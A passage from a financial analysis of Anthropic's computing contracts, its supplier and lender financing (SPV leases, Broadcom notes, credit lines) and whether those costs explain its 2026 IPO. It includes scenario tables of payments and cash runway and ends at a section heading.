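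Many of these contracts set a minimum spend. If a customer commits to spending at least $10 billion but uses only $7 billion worth of capacity, it still owes the remaining $3 billion, a payment called a true-up. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon include true-ups, with some adjustments and exceptions, and using less capacity than expected does not release Anthropic from them, as Zinner explains.

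Suppliers want customers to commit to minimum payments because most of the spending comes before they can charge for anything. They have to buy land, power equipment and chips, and many borrow to do so. If the customer leaves, the supplier still owes its lenders and is left with chips that quickly lose value. A signed minimum makes it easier to borrow, although its value depends on the customer's ability to pay. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), some of the capacity Anthropic has ordered is waiting for financing that suppliers plan to raise against the contracts.

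Anthropic's commitment to pay matters most to its small suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors compared the yearly value of Anthropic's contracts with each supplier's revenue. The contracts equaled 1.5% of revenue at Amazon, 2.1% at Microsoft and about 4% at Google's parent, Alphabet, so all three could absorb the loss of Anthropic as a customer. They equaled 39% at Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, and 63% at SpaceX. At Nscale, a young data-center company, the contract was worth about 23 times revenue, so its lenders are relying largely on Anthropic.

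### The contracts by supplier

Anthropic uses several kinds of chips. Google designs AI chips called TPUs, and Amazon designs AI chips called Trainium. Nvidia and AMD sell graphics processors (GPUs), which many AI companies use. The industry measures data centers by the electricity they can draw, and one gigawatt (GW) is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

The amounts and dates below come mainly from the S-1 and its November 2 amendment, as Sean and Zinner reported them. The power figures come from an analyst note by Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and may not cover exactly the same capacity as the contracts.

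| Supplier | Amount | Chips | Period | Power | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | TPUs | April 2026 to July 2033 | 5 GW, with Broadcom | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Trainium | May 2026 to April 2036 | Up to 5 GW | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Not stated | November 2026 to June 2033 | Not stated | After a serious breach, or for any stage Microsoft has not delivered |
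| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Nvidia GPUs | May 2026 into 2029 | Not stated | 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for one contract and March 2027 for the other |
| Google and others, extra capacity | Estimated $125 billion to $150 billion | TPUs | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Not stated | Not stated; the cost depends on delivery, use and price |
| Akamai | About $11.6 billion | Not stated | Seven years | Not stated | Not stated |

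The first three rows add up to $276.2 billion that Anthropic must pay whether or not it needs the capacity. The SpaceX figure is a maximum, so including it would overstate what Anthropic must pay.

Anthropic also has contracts with Nscale and with Lambda, which rents out GPUs. Kahn does not give separate amounts for them, but his totals leave about $85 billion for all suppliers other than the four largest. Anthropic also runs its models on AMD chips, but it may not have a purchase contract with AMD, since it could rent the chips from a cloud company.

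AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) sorts the contracts it has found by how easily the buyer can cancel. It counts $671.5 billion for Anthropic and marks $441.7 billion of that as non-cancelable and $218 billion as partly cancelable. No other buyer on its list has a contract marked non-cancelable. This may reflect differences in disclosure more than Anthropic's bargaining, because OpenAI, the largest buyer on the list, had made no public filing and most of its cancellation terms were unknown.

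### The SpaceX contracts

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, rents computing capacity built on Nvidia chips to Anthropic. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* reported a price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Under further deals made by October, the price will rise to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December.

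Either company can end these contracts early. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had requested the short term. Under the original terms, either side could have given notice from about August 2026. The later terms moved the earliest notice date to January 2027, which gives Anthropic more certainty but commits it for longer.

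If demand falls, Anthropic could leave the contracts at short notice and stop paying about $37 billion a year. But SpaceX has the same right to leave. One contract could end by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May, before much of the capacity Anthropic has ordered elsewhere is ready. SpaceX would lose its largest customer, so it has a strong reason to stay unless it needs the chips itself or finds someone who will pay more.

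### What was public in March 2026

When Bloomberg and The Information reported on a possible IPO in late March, most of these contracts were unannounced or unsigned. Anthropic had disclosed a $30 billion commitment to Microsoft's Azure cloud service in November 2025, according to AllMind. The minimum in the filing is $44.9 billion, so the companies presumably expanded the deal.

Anthropic signed its main Google contract in March. On April 6, it announced a TPU agreement with Google and Broadcom, a chip company that helps supply TPUs, but gave no dollar figure. It signed the Amazon contract in April and the SpaceX contracts between May and October. The Amazon and SpaceX contracts, all signed after the March reports, account for $230.5 billion, or 58% of the amounts in the table for the four largest suppliers.

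The published totals rose quickly as more contracts became public. After Anthropic submitted its draft paperwork in June, InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* put the disclosed commitments to Amazon, Google and SpaceX at about $145 billion. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* attributed the rush of deals to unexpectedly strong demand for Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork products.

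In September, the investment research firm 22V Research (2026) estimated from the deals that Anthropic's computing capacity would grow from 2 GW at the start of 2026 to more than 30 GW by the end of the decade. It warned that the timing could be imprecise. The estimate relied partly on a conference call in which Broadcom indicated that Anthropic would need 5 GW in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028.

### Why the press totals differ

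The S-1 that Anthropic published on October 26 described individual contracts but left the overall total blank. Reporters calculated their own totals, which differed widely. One of those totals appeared in the headline of Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

| Total | Reported by | What it appears to count |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases, including $389.9 billion from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX |
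| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of contracts, plus $125 billion to $150 billion for the extra TPU capacity |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | The $475 billion, plus the extra TPU capacity and chip leases |
| $800 billion | Downing | TPU and GPU contracts, without a clear breakdown |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | Anthropic's own total for purchases and leases, from November 2 |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | The same total, updated on November 10 |

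Kahn does not show how he reached $750 billion, but three amounts add up to $750.2 billion: $475 billion of cloud purchases, the top estimate of $150 billion for extra TPUs, and $125.2 billion of rent under Anthropic Direct, the company's program for leasing chips and data-center capacity through partners.

Downing's figure is harder to reconstruct. His total is $50 billion higher than Kahn's. The $125.2 billion of rent excludes interest, which could explain some or all of the difference, though this is a guess.

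Anthropic's own figures are the best guide to the total, but they mix different kinds of obligation. It is unclear whether they include the extra TPU capacity, which Anthropic leaves out of its table of contractual obligations. The total can also change quickly. The Google minimum alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between October 26 and November 2.

Zinner notes that an earlier press report put the Google contract at $200 billion over five years, while the S-1 gave a minimum of $114.5 billion over about seven. Both could be right if the $200 billion included some of the extra TPU capacity or expected spending above the minimum.

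Forlini also wrote that Anthropic signed a $417 billion deal with various providers on December 31, 2025. This is almost certainly a mistake. Anthropic signed with Microsoft in November 2025, with Google and Amazon in the spring of 2026 and with SpaceX from May onward. Those contracts came to $389.9 billion in the October filing. A separate $417 billion deal would have brought the total to more than $800 billion, far above the maximum in Forlini's headline.

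Anthropic's annual balance sheet is dated December 31. Companies often add a note to their annual accounts about large contracts signed after the balance sheet date, and Forlini probably read "after December 31" as the day of signing. Forlini similarly dates the start of Anthropic Direct's contracts to around September 30, the end of a quarter. Anthropic's November amendment used September 30 as a cutoff, totaling contracts signed "as of and after" it. The $417 billion is therefore more likely to be a total for many contracts signed during 2026.

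### When the payments fall due

Anthropic expects to pay $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. It expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, including the $70.7 billion, and the other $449.3 billion later. The commitments therefore average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to December 2030. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure at an annual rate of about $39 billion.

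Some of these payments may never come due. According to the November 2 amendment, $213.8 billion of the commitments, almost a quarter of the total, depended on a supplier getting financing, facilities or approvals, or came with rights to terminate. But Anthropic expected to pay only $4.3 billion of that by September 2027, so these conditions could reduce its first-year payments only slightly.

Anthropic could end up paying more than the $69.8 billion it then expected to pay within 12 months. Cape Fear Advisors estimated that about $45.8 billion of that total was due to Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom and other longer-term suppliers. Subtracting this and the $4.3 billion of conditional payments leaves $19.7 billion, about what the SpaceX contracts would cost up to the earliest dates on which they could end. If Anthropic counted the contracts only to those dates, keeping the capacity through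 September would add roughly $15 billion.

### What happens if growth slows

Anthropic's payments are fixed years ahead, even though many of its customers can still cut what they pay the company. Anthropic acknowledged in the S-1 that it "must grow" its "customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its commitments.

Two scenarios show how much depends on growth. In the first, Anthropic's revenue grows by 20% a quarter from its third-quarter level of $17.0 billion. That is less than half the third quarter's growth rate and close to the pace that Sacra's run-rate estimates imply for the following months. In the second, revenue grows by 10% a quarter. The payments are the same in both scenarios, and for simplicity other costs, excluding the charges for donations, stay at their third-quarter level.

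| Year to September 2027 | Revenue grows 20% a quarter | Revenue grows 10% a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $109.2 billion | $86.6 billion |
| Payments under signed contracts | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| Other costs | $22.7 billion | $22.7 billion |
| Left over | $15.8 billion | A shortfall of $6.8 billion |

Revenue is 21% lower in the second case, which is enough to turn a surplus into a shortfall. If Anthropic paid only for the capacity it used, it could cut its compute bill too. A price war would also push Anthropic towards a shortfall, because the company would earn less from the same chips.

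Actual results would differ, since other costs would probably rise and contract payments aren't always made in the same period that the expense is recorded. A shortfall of this size wouldn't threaten the company soon. Sean calculated that Anthropic had $146.7 billion available in cash, short-term investments and undrawn credit, about twice the coming year's payments, and the IPO then raised another $91.6 billion.

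The later years are riskier. In the slower case, revenue would reach $24.8 billion in the last quarter of the example, an annual rate of about $99 billion. If it then stopped growing, it would not cover the $117 billion a year, on average, that Anthropic has committed to spend from October 2027 to the end of 2030, before salaries and other costs. Anthropic could draw on its cash for a while and cancel any contracts that allow it. After that, it would need new financing or easier terms from its suppliers.

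### How Anthropic tries to limit the risk

Anthropic spreads its work across chips from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD. Its own software, which it calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", assigns each task to particular chips. If one type of chip is scarce or expensive, Anthropic can move some of the work to another. This lowers costs and makes it harder for any one supplier to dictate terms.

The minimum payments limit how much money this flexibility can save. Sean calculated that the Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums together average about $34 billion a year. If Anthropic moved so much work from Amazon to Google that it fell below Amazon's minimum, it would pay Google for the capacity it used and still owe Amazon the shortfall. Moving work between suppliers is therefore more useful when one supplier has a problem than when overall demand for Claude falls.

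Anthropic also relies on companies that compete with it. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all need chips for their own AI products, and Anthropic warned in the S-1 that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". They may also learn about its plans from the capacity it orders. But they own shares in Anthropic, collect large payments from it and use its models, so they are unlikely to cut it off deliberately. In a general shortage, though, a supplier might earn more by using scarce chips for its own products.

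Anthropic Direct is partly an attempt to reduce this dependence, but Anthropic will still depend on outside partners to provide the buildings and power and to run the data centers.

Staged delivery also gives Anthropic some protection, because it doesn't have to pay for all the capacity at once and can cancel any stage that Microsoft fails to deliver. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late. Cancelling a late stage would save Anthropic money but leave it without chips it had planned to use. It might then have to rent replacements at short notice, which was expensive in the third quarter.

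The most direct remedy is to make revenue harder to cancel. Anthropic offers large customers discounts for committing to a minimum spend, which passes some of its own obligation on to them. At the end of September, customers had committed to spend $13.8 billion, only about a fifth of what Anthropic must pay its suppliers in the following 12 months.

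## Loans, notes and leases that pay for chips and data centers

Anthropic rents nearly all the hardware it has promised to pay for. In the first half of 2026, it spent $482 million on property and equipment, about 5% of what it spent on computing and infrastructure. Global Data Center Hub (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that the value of Anthropic's leases that had not yet started rose from about $50.2 billion at the end of 2025 to about $321.4 billion by June 30.

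An uncommenced lease is one a company has signed for an asset, such as a building or chips, that it cannot use yet. The company discloses the lease in the notes to its accounts, but adds it to the balance sheet, as both an asset and a debt, only when the asset is available to use. Anthropic's uncommenced leases start between 2026 and 2028, so its reported debts should rise steeply over those years even if it signs nothing more.

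### How another company buys the chips

The largest chip deals use a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that exists for one transaction. The SPV borrows from investors, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic. It uses the rent to pay interest and repay the investors. If Anthropic stops paying, the investors can claim the chips and sell or lease them to someone else.

Suppose an SPV borrows $1 billion for five years at 6% to buy chips, which it leases to Anthropic. Rent of $237 million at the end of each year would repay the loan with interest. Anthropic would pay $1.19 billion in total, 19% more than the chips cost. But it would not need $1 billion at the start, and it could use the chips to earn money from customers while paying for them.

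The investors risk Anthropic stopping payments before the five years are up. Anthropic had only $41 million of revenue in 2023, so they have no long record to study. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains that a supplier can reduce the investors' risk by promising to cover part of any loss. The supplier gains because the loan pays for its products, and it doesn't have to put up the purchase price itself.

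### Broadcom's $42 billion of notes

Broadcom, which helps supply Google's TPU chips, also agreed to lend to Anthropic itself. The companies' note agreement took effect on March 31, 2026, five days after The Information's report on the IPO discussions.

An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom for a quarterly fee. Anthropic can issue Broadcom a note instead of paying the fee right away. It cannot draw the money in cash, according to Rijo, so Broadcom is in effect letting it postpone the fee.

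Notes issued in normal conditions carry interest of 9% a year, and those issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period" carry 13%. Instead of collecting this interest, Broadcom adds it to the debt each quarter, and the next quarter's interest is higher as a result. A $1 billion note at 9% grows by $22.5 million in its first quarter and $23.0 million in its second. After five years, or 20 quarters, Anthropic would owe

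$1 billion × (1 + 0.09/4)²⁰ = $1.56 billion.

At 13% it would owe $1.90 billion.

Anthropic would issue notes as the rent fell due, so most would have less time to grow. If it issued $2.1 billion of notes every quarter for five years, using the full $42 billion, it would owe about $52 billion at the end.

Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of TPU capacity, and notes from Broadcom could finance about a third of that, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. The rent averages $25 billion a year, so the maximum of $42 billion would cover about 20 months. Broadcom can name a financing partner for the arrangement. The notes can convert into Anthropic shares, as Amazon's can.

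In April 2026 Anthropic gave Broadcom some protection by putting cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and it may have to add more. Anthropic also warned that certain defaults could make much of its lease debt due immediately and limit its use of the notes to pay that debt. The notes could therefore help Anthropic through a period of weak sales but might be unavailable in a severe crisis.

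Anthropic did not expect to sell any notes before its IPO, and it may not need to sell many afterwards. Its cash and short-term investments at the end of September, plus the $91.6 billion from the IPO, came to more than five times the $42 billion. With that much unspent money, Anthropic has little reason to borrow at 9%, so for now the notes are mainly a backup in case it needs more cash.

### The $34.5 billion deal for Google's chips

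In June 2026, outside investors agreed to finance another set of chips. Apollo (2026) announced the deal with Broadcom and Blackstone as the start of a platform that could finance more than 20 GW of computing capacity through 2028 for AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. A special-purpose vehicle called AI XPV Platform buys more than 1 GW of racks, or cabinets, of TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years.

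Funds managed by Apollo led the lending, alongside Blackstone and global banks. The announcement rounded the total to $35 billion. Epoch AI puts the total at $34.5 billion, divided into three parts called tranches.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
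| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Last |

The investors release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, which keeps the debt roughly in line with the value of the equipment they could claim after a default. Epoch AI expected them to pay out around $24 billion by the summer of 2027.

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 investors, and Broadcom covers any remaining shortfall. Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2026), which refers to Anthropic only as "a customer", puts Broadcom's maximum exposure at $29 billion. That exposure rises as racks arrive and falls as Anthropic pays rent.

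The unsupported $4.5 billion is the best evidence in the deal of what investors thought of Anthropic itself. The investors who supplied it relied on Anthropic's rent and the resale value of the chips, but they provided only 13% of the money and charged 8.5%. The A2 investors accepted 2.75 percentage points less, but they had both Broadcom's support and an earlier claim on the money. The support alone was therefore worth at most 2.75 points, or $660 million a year on $24 billion.

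Without Broadcom's support, the B investors wanted 8.5%, almost as much as the 9% that Broadcom charges on its notes, so Broadcom isn't obviously lending at a bargain rate. The comparison is imperfect because the B investors have a claim on the chips and receive their interest from the rent, whereas Broadcom waits for its interest but may get shares.

### The $63 billion deal in October

On October 26, the day Anthropic published its S-1, Broadcom and four financial firms announced a larger deal of the same type. According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), a new SPV will buy Broadcom's AI chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. Anthropic (2026) expected the TPU capacity it ordered from Google and Broadcom in April to start arriving then too, so the deal probably pays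 for part of that order.

Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging a first-lien loan, which gives its lenders the first claim on the equipment. Blackstone is providing money for a second-lien loan, whose lenders have the next claim. In *브로드컴, 앤트로픽 AI칩 구매에 630억달러 조달 지원*, the South Korean journalist 황 (2026) reports that Reuters put the first-lien loan at about $43.5 billion, or 69% of the total. That leaves about $19.5 billion for the second-lien loan.

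Broadcom promised "residual value support" equal to the first-lien loan. Residual value is what equipment is worth after some years of use, and the value of AI chips can fall quickly when better ones come out. The companies did not publish the conditions under which Broadcom would have to pay, so outsiders can't tell whether this protects lenders more or less than the June backstop did.

Lenders appear to have become more willing to rely on Anthropic. The debt not covered by Broadcom's support rose from $4.5 billion in June, or 13% of the total, to about $19.5 billion in October, or 31%. But Broadcom described Blackstone as the sole provider of the "committed portion" of the second-lien loan, which implies that nobody had yet promised the rest.

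### Anthropic Direct

Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips itself and has partners house them in dedicated data centers. The partners find the land, arrange the power, provide the buildings and run the sites. The first of these data centers opened in 2026. The S-1 names Fluidstack, a data center developer and operator, as one of the partners.

Anthropic says it secures data-center space early "while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). Investors committed up to $34.5 million per megawatt for the TPU racks, compared with an average of $10.6 million per megawatt for the five data centers in the table below. These figures are debt rather than full costs, but they suggest that the chips cost about three times as much as the buildings. Ordering the buildings first lets Anthropic reserve scarce space and power while delaying its decisions about the more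 expensive chips.

Forlini describes the $125.2 billion as rent for compute under Anthropic Direct, while a Reuters article carried by KSL describes it as the cost of leasing TPUs. Both can be right, because the program includes leasing TPUs. Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom also run for five years, while some of its power and building contracts run for 20. The $125.2 billion therefore probably covers only chip rent and excludes the additional cost of land, buildings and electricity.

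The 20-year contracts include yearly price increases and "take-or-pay" terms, under which Anthropic pays for the capacity even if it goes unused. Some planned sites will have their own gas-fired power plants, and Anthropic bears their fuel costs, with no upper limit. It also guaranteed up to $500 million of a data-center provider's power contract and has promised to cover any increases in consumers' electricity prices that its data centers cause.

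Each of these contracts could outlast several generations of chips. Global Data Center Hub argues that chip lenders can sell the chips if a borrower defaults, whereas the owner of a gas plant built for Anthropic depends on Anthropic paying for two decades. This probably overstates the difference, because Epoch AI notes that sites with a large power connection and permits are hard to find, so another AI company might well take over a site that Anthropic left. In a general AI slump, though, both the chips and the power plants would be hard to sell.

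### The $50 billion US data-center plan

In November 2025, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure, which press coverage of the possible IPO cited the following March. Fluidstack is a partner in both this plan and Anthropic Direct. Epoch AI identified about $15.2 billion of debt for five data centers that Fluidstack will lease for Anthropic's use.

| Site | Project sponsor | Capacity for computing equipment | Debt |
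|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.70 billion |

The $34.5 billion for TPU racks brings the debt to $49.7 billion. The closeness to $50 billion may be partly a coincidence, but much of the money for what Anthropic called its investment evidently comes from lenders, whom Anthropic will repay through its rent.

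Project companies sponsored by TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% to build the buildings at Lake Mariner, and TeraWulf promised to fund their completion. As TeraWulf delivers each building, Fluidstack starts paying rent under a ten-year lease, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for operating services. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment toward the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. The fairly high interest rate suggests that lenders still worried about construction delays and the limits of Google's promise.

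Epoch AI concluded from these deals that a lack of financing is unlikely to limit AI companies' computing capacity in the near term. It considered Anthropic a good test because much of the financing was arranged before the company's revenue jumped. But the TPU deal, which accounts for 69% of the debt, was announced in June, after Anthropic's run-rate revenue had passed $47 billion. The evidence mostly shows that lenders will finance a company whose sales are growing extremely fast, and is less informative about what they would do if growth slowed.

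### The bank credit line

Anthropic can also borrow directly from banks. In August 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic expects to match SpaceX’s record IPO size or top it* reported that Anthropic was about to complete a revolving credit facility larger than its target of roughly $10 billion. This kind of facility lets a company borrow up to a limit, repay the money and borrow again.

Sean put cash, short-term investments and undrawn credit at $146.7 billion. Cash and short-term investments were $131.9 billion at the end of September, which suggests a final credit line of about $14.8 billion. That would have paid for about four and a half months of compute at the third quarter's rate. It can cover a temporary gap between bills and customers' payments, but it is far too small to finance the long-term contracts.

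### Are suppliers paying for their own sales?

Suppliers have offered Anthropic up to $77 billion in financing. Forlini lists $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon, whose money is tied to the equity investments described earlier. Critics call such deals circular because the supplier's money comes back to it as sales.

If Broadcom accepts a $1 billion note for a quarter's rent, it has supplied the equipment in return for a promise to pay later. Its order book may look full even if its customer can't yet afford the orders. Broadcom expects its AI chip revenue to reach about $115 billion in its 2027 financial year and to double the year after. It expects Anthropic to be its largest compute customer in 2027. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that the financing amounted to "quite a concentrated bet" on the revenue of two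 companies, presumably Anthropic and OpenAI.

In *Inside Broadcom's Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips*, Campbell and Pau called the June deal a risky attempt by Broadcom to increase its sales, and noted that the announcement had not explained Broadcom's role. Anthropic acknowledged "potential conflicts of interest" in relying on Broadcom for both hardware and financing. A company that owes its chip supplier billions of dollars may find it harder to negotiate prices or buy from a competitor.

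Broadcom's chief financial officer, Amie Thuener, said the company's support was helping two leading AI labs "bridge the gap" between their current cash flow and the large upfront investments they have to make, according to SiliconANGLE. That description is reasonable if the labs' revenue grows as planned, but if it doesn't, Broadcom will have helped them order chips they can't pay for.

Outside lenders, not suppliers, provide most of the cash in the two SPV deals, which is one reply to the critics. But Broadcom protects most of those lenders, so when they accept 5.75%, they are judging Broadcom's ability to pay as much as Anthropic's. The roughly $24 billion of debt that Broadcom doesn't support, about a quarter of the two deals' total, is better evidence that independent investors trust Anthropic.

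In August, Nvidia announced a plan to work with six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI computing over the long term. The plan would leave more of the judgment about the equipment's value to investors. As 황 explains, the firms are meant to assess that value independently, whereas Broadcom takes on part of the risk that its chips lose value.

A more persuasive reply is that Anthropic's customers already pay for its compute. Third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion was well above the cost of compute, no single customer dominated sales, and Anthropic had not planned to issue any Broadcom notes by then. Suppliers' money going around in a circle can't explain sales on that scale. But most of the leases in these deals had yet to start, and Anthropic will need much more revenue to pay the rent.

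Broadcom could lose up to about $114.5 billion on the June backstop, the October support and the notes combined, if none of them overlap. That is about three years of operating cash flow at the pace of the six months to May 3, 2026, when Broadcom generated $18.8 billion. The credit rating agency Moody's warned that several large deals in a short period could increase Broadcom's financial risk.

Broadcom would lose that much only if it lent the full $42 billion, Anthropic repaid none of it and the chips became worthless. But some of those losses could easily happen at the same time. If Anthropic couldn't pay, Broadcom would have to compensate the lenders while losing a very large customer, and it would be trying to sell used chips in a market with one fewer major buyer.

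## Whether computing costs explain the decision to list

Anthropic received about $117.6 billion before fees in November 2026. The IPO brought in $91.6 billion, and seven technology companies paid $26 billion for shares in a private sale conditional on the IPO. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was well above its compute bill, and at the end of September it had almost twice as much in cash and short-term investments as it expected to pay under its compute contracts over the following year. Lenders and suppliers also finance much of the hardware. These facts weaken the usual explanation that Anthropic needed the money to pay for compute, though its contracts are large enough to make that believable.

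### Who gave this explanation

In March 2026, the idea that Anthropic would list to pay for computing was mostly an inference. Coverage of the possible IPO mentioned Anthropic's plan to invest $50 billion in US data centers, and the company had announced a $30 billion commitment to Microsoft's cloud. Investors had supplied $30 billion in February, and bankers expected a share sale to raise more than $60 billion. An outsider could reasonably conclude from these figures that Anthropic was short of money for computing. This conclusion had a weakness, because Anthropic planned to rent most of the capacity. Other companies would pay the upfront costs, and Anthropic would pay them back over several years.

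Anthropic gave no reason for going public when it announced its draft filing on June 1. On June 4, Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders, said the cost of training AI models was driving companies like Anthropic to go public, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Says Training Costs Drive AI Companies Toward Public Market* (2026). Her explanation was convenient, because future shareholders would rather hear that their money will train better models than that it will help earlier investors sell their shares.

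Compute used to answer customers' requests produces revenue almost at once, but a training run can take months, and the company recovers its cost only if the finished model sells. In the first half of 2026, most of Anthropic's compute went to research and other uses that customers didn't pay for directly, which are the uses investors would most plausibly have to finance. Investors hardly had to do so in that half, because revenue covered the whole compute bill and left $7.3 billion for salaries and other costs, only $0.7 billion less than the company needed.

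Another version of the argument is that AI companies sell their products below cost. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* described AI usage as still partly subsidized and predicted that prices would change under pressure from public investors. If Anthropic sold below cost overall, it would need outside money just to serve its customers, and it would need more as sales grew. The S-1 later showed a gross margin of 85% for the first half, so while some heavy users on fixed subscriptions may well cost more than they pay, they can't be typical.

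In October, Anthropic emphasized how much compute it needs. Forlini quoted the S-1 on the company's dependence on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", and judged that future costs could far exceed its ability to pay. Anthropic also warned prospective shareholders about investments "that may seem irresponsibly large at first glance", a phrase in the full headline of Collins (2026), *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*. This warning about its spending plans would make sense whether or not the company was short of cash, because managers who plan to invest this way have good reason to say so before taking on millions of new owners.

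Much of the press treated the motive as obvious. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic files SEC paperwork as AI giant prepares for major IPO*, described Anthropic as seeking capital for the AI buildout. The day after trading began, Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part*, wrote that shareholders would be watching the company's progress toward no longer needing constant injections of capital from investors and vendors. But Anthropic's operations had generated $6.6 billion of cash over the previous nine months. Its suppliers' financing is a better reason to call Anthropic dependent on outside capital, because without it the company would have to pay for far more equipment in advance.

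### What a prospectus says about the use of the money

SEC rules require a prospectus to state, in its "use of proceeds" section, the main purposes for which the company will use the money it raises and the approximate amount for each. A company with no specific plan can say so, but must then explain its main reasons for the offering. Companies often answer in broad terms such as "general corporate purposes". Many also say they want to create a public market for their shares and make it easier to raise money later.

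Anthropic was similarly general about how it would use the money from its private rounds. When it announced the Series H in May, it listed several uses but gave no amount for any of them (Anthropic, 2026).

Even an exact list of how the proceeds would be used would be weak evidence of motive, because money is interchangeable. Suppose Anthropic spent all $91.6 billion of its IPO proceeds on compute. It could then move $91.6 billion of other money from compute to salaries or acquisitions. The stated use would be accurate, but the IPO would in effect have paid for the salaries or acquisitions. Showing what the IPO made possible would require knowing what Anthropic could not have afforded without it.

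The shares sold by existing holders raised no money for compute. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover page that the company receives nothing from those sales, so the $117.6 billion excludes the proceeds.

### The money raised compared with the bills

The $117.6 billion can look like plenty or very little, depending on the comparison.

| Obligation | Amount | What $117.6 billion would cover |
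|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure at the third-quarter 2026 rate | $9.86 billion a quarter | About 12 quarters |
| Contract payments in the 12 months after September 2026 | $70.7 billion | All of them, with $46.9 billion left |
| Contract payments up to the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion | 26% |
| Forlini's total from the October filing | $542 billion to $567 billion | About a fifth |
| Anthropic's own total on November 10 | $900.9 billion | 13% |

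The 12-quarter figure is misleading because Anthropic's payments are about to rise. They average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, and at that rate the same money would last only one year.

The small percentages are also misleading because few companies hold enough cash to cover many years of future purchases. They expect to pay for most of them from sales. PitchBook calculated in June that the Series H valuation of $965 billion implied revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Payments of $117 billion would take 26% to 34% of that. If the business grows as much as its investors assumed in May, sales will cover the contracts and much of the IPO money won't be needed for them.

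A better test is how long Anthropic could keep paying if its sales were lower than expected. The next table starts with the $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held at the end of September. The table assumes that the company pays $70.7 billion under its contracts in the first year and $117 billion a year after that, while its other costs stay at $22.7 billion a year. It also assumes that Anthropic borrows no money and cancels no contracts.

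| Revenue | Cash runs out without November's money | Cash runs out with November's money |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to half its third-quarter level and stays there | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 |
| Stays at its third-quarter level | Early 2029 | Late 2030 |
| Grows 10% a quarter for a year, then stops growing | Late 2030 | After 2030 |

These dates are rough. Anthropic's cash would probably last longer, because it could leave the SpaceX contracts at short notice, some suppliers may never deliver, and it would cut other costs long before the money ran out. But customers' payments could arrive more slowly if growth stopped, and defaults on some of its leases could make debts due early.

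Anthropic had no urgent need for the IPO money. Even if revenue had halved at once, it could have paid its bills until about the middle of 2028 without it. The new money would add about a year in that case, and considerably more if revenue stopped growing instead. It therefore looks mainly like a reserve for the years when the largest contracts are running, in case revenue doesn't cover them.

### Why raise the money so early?

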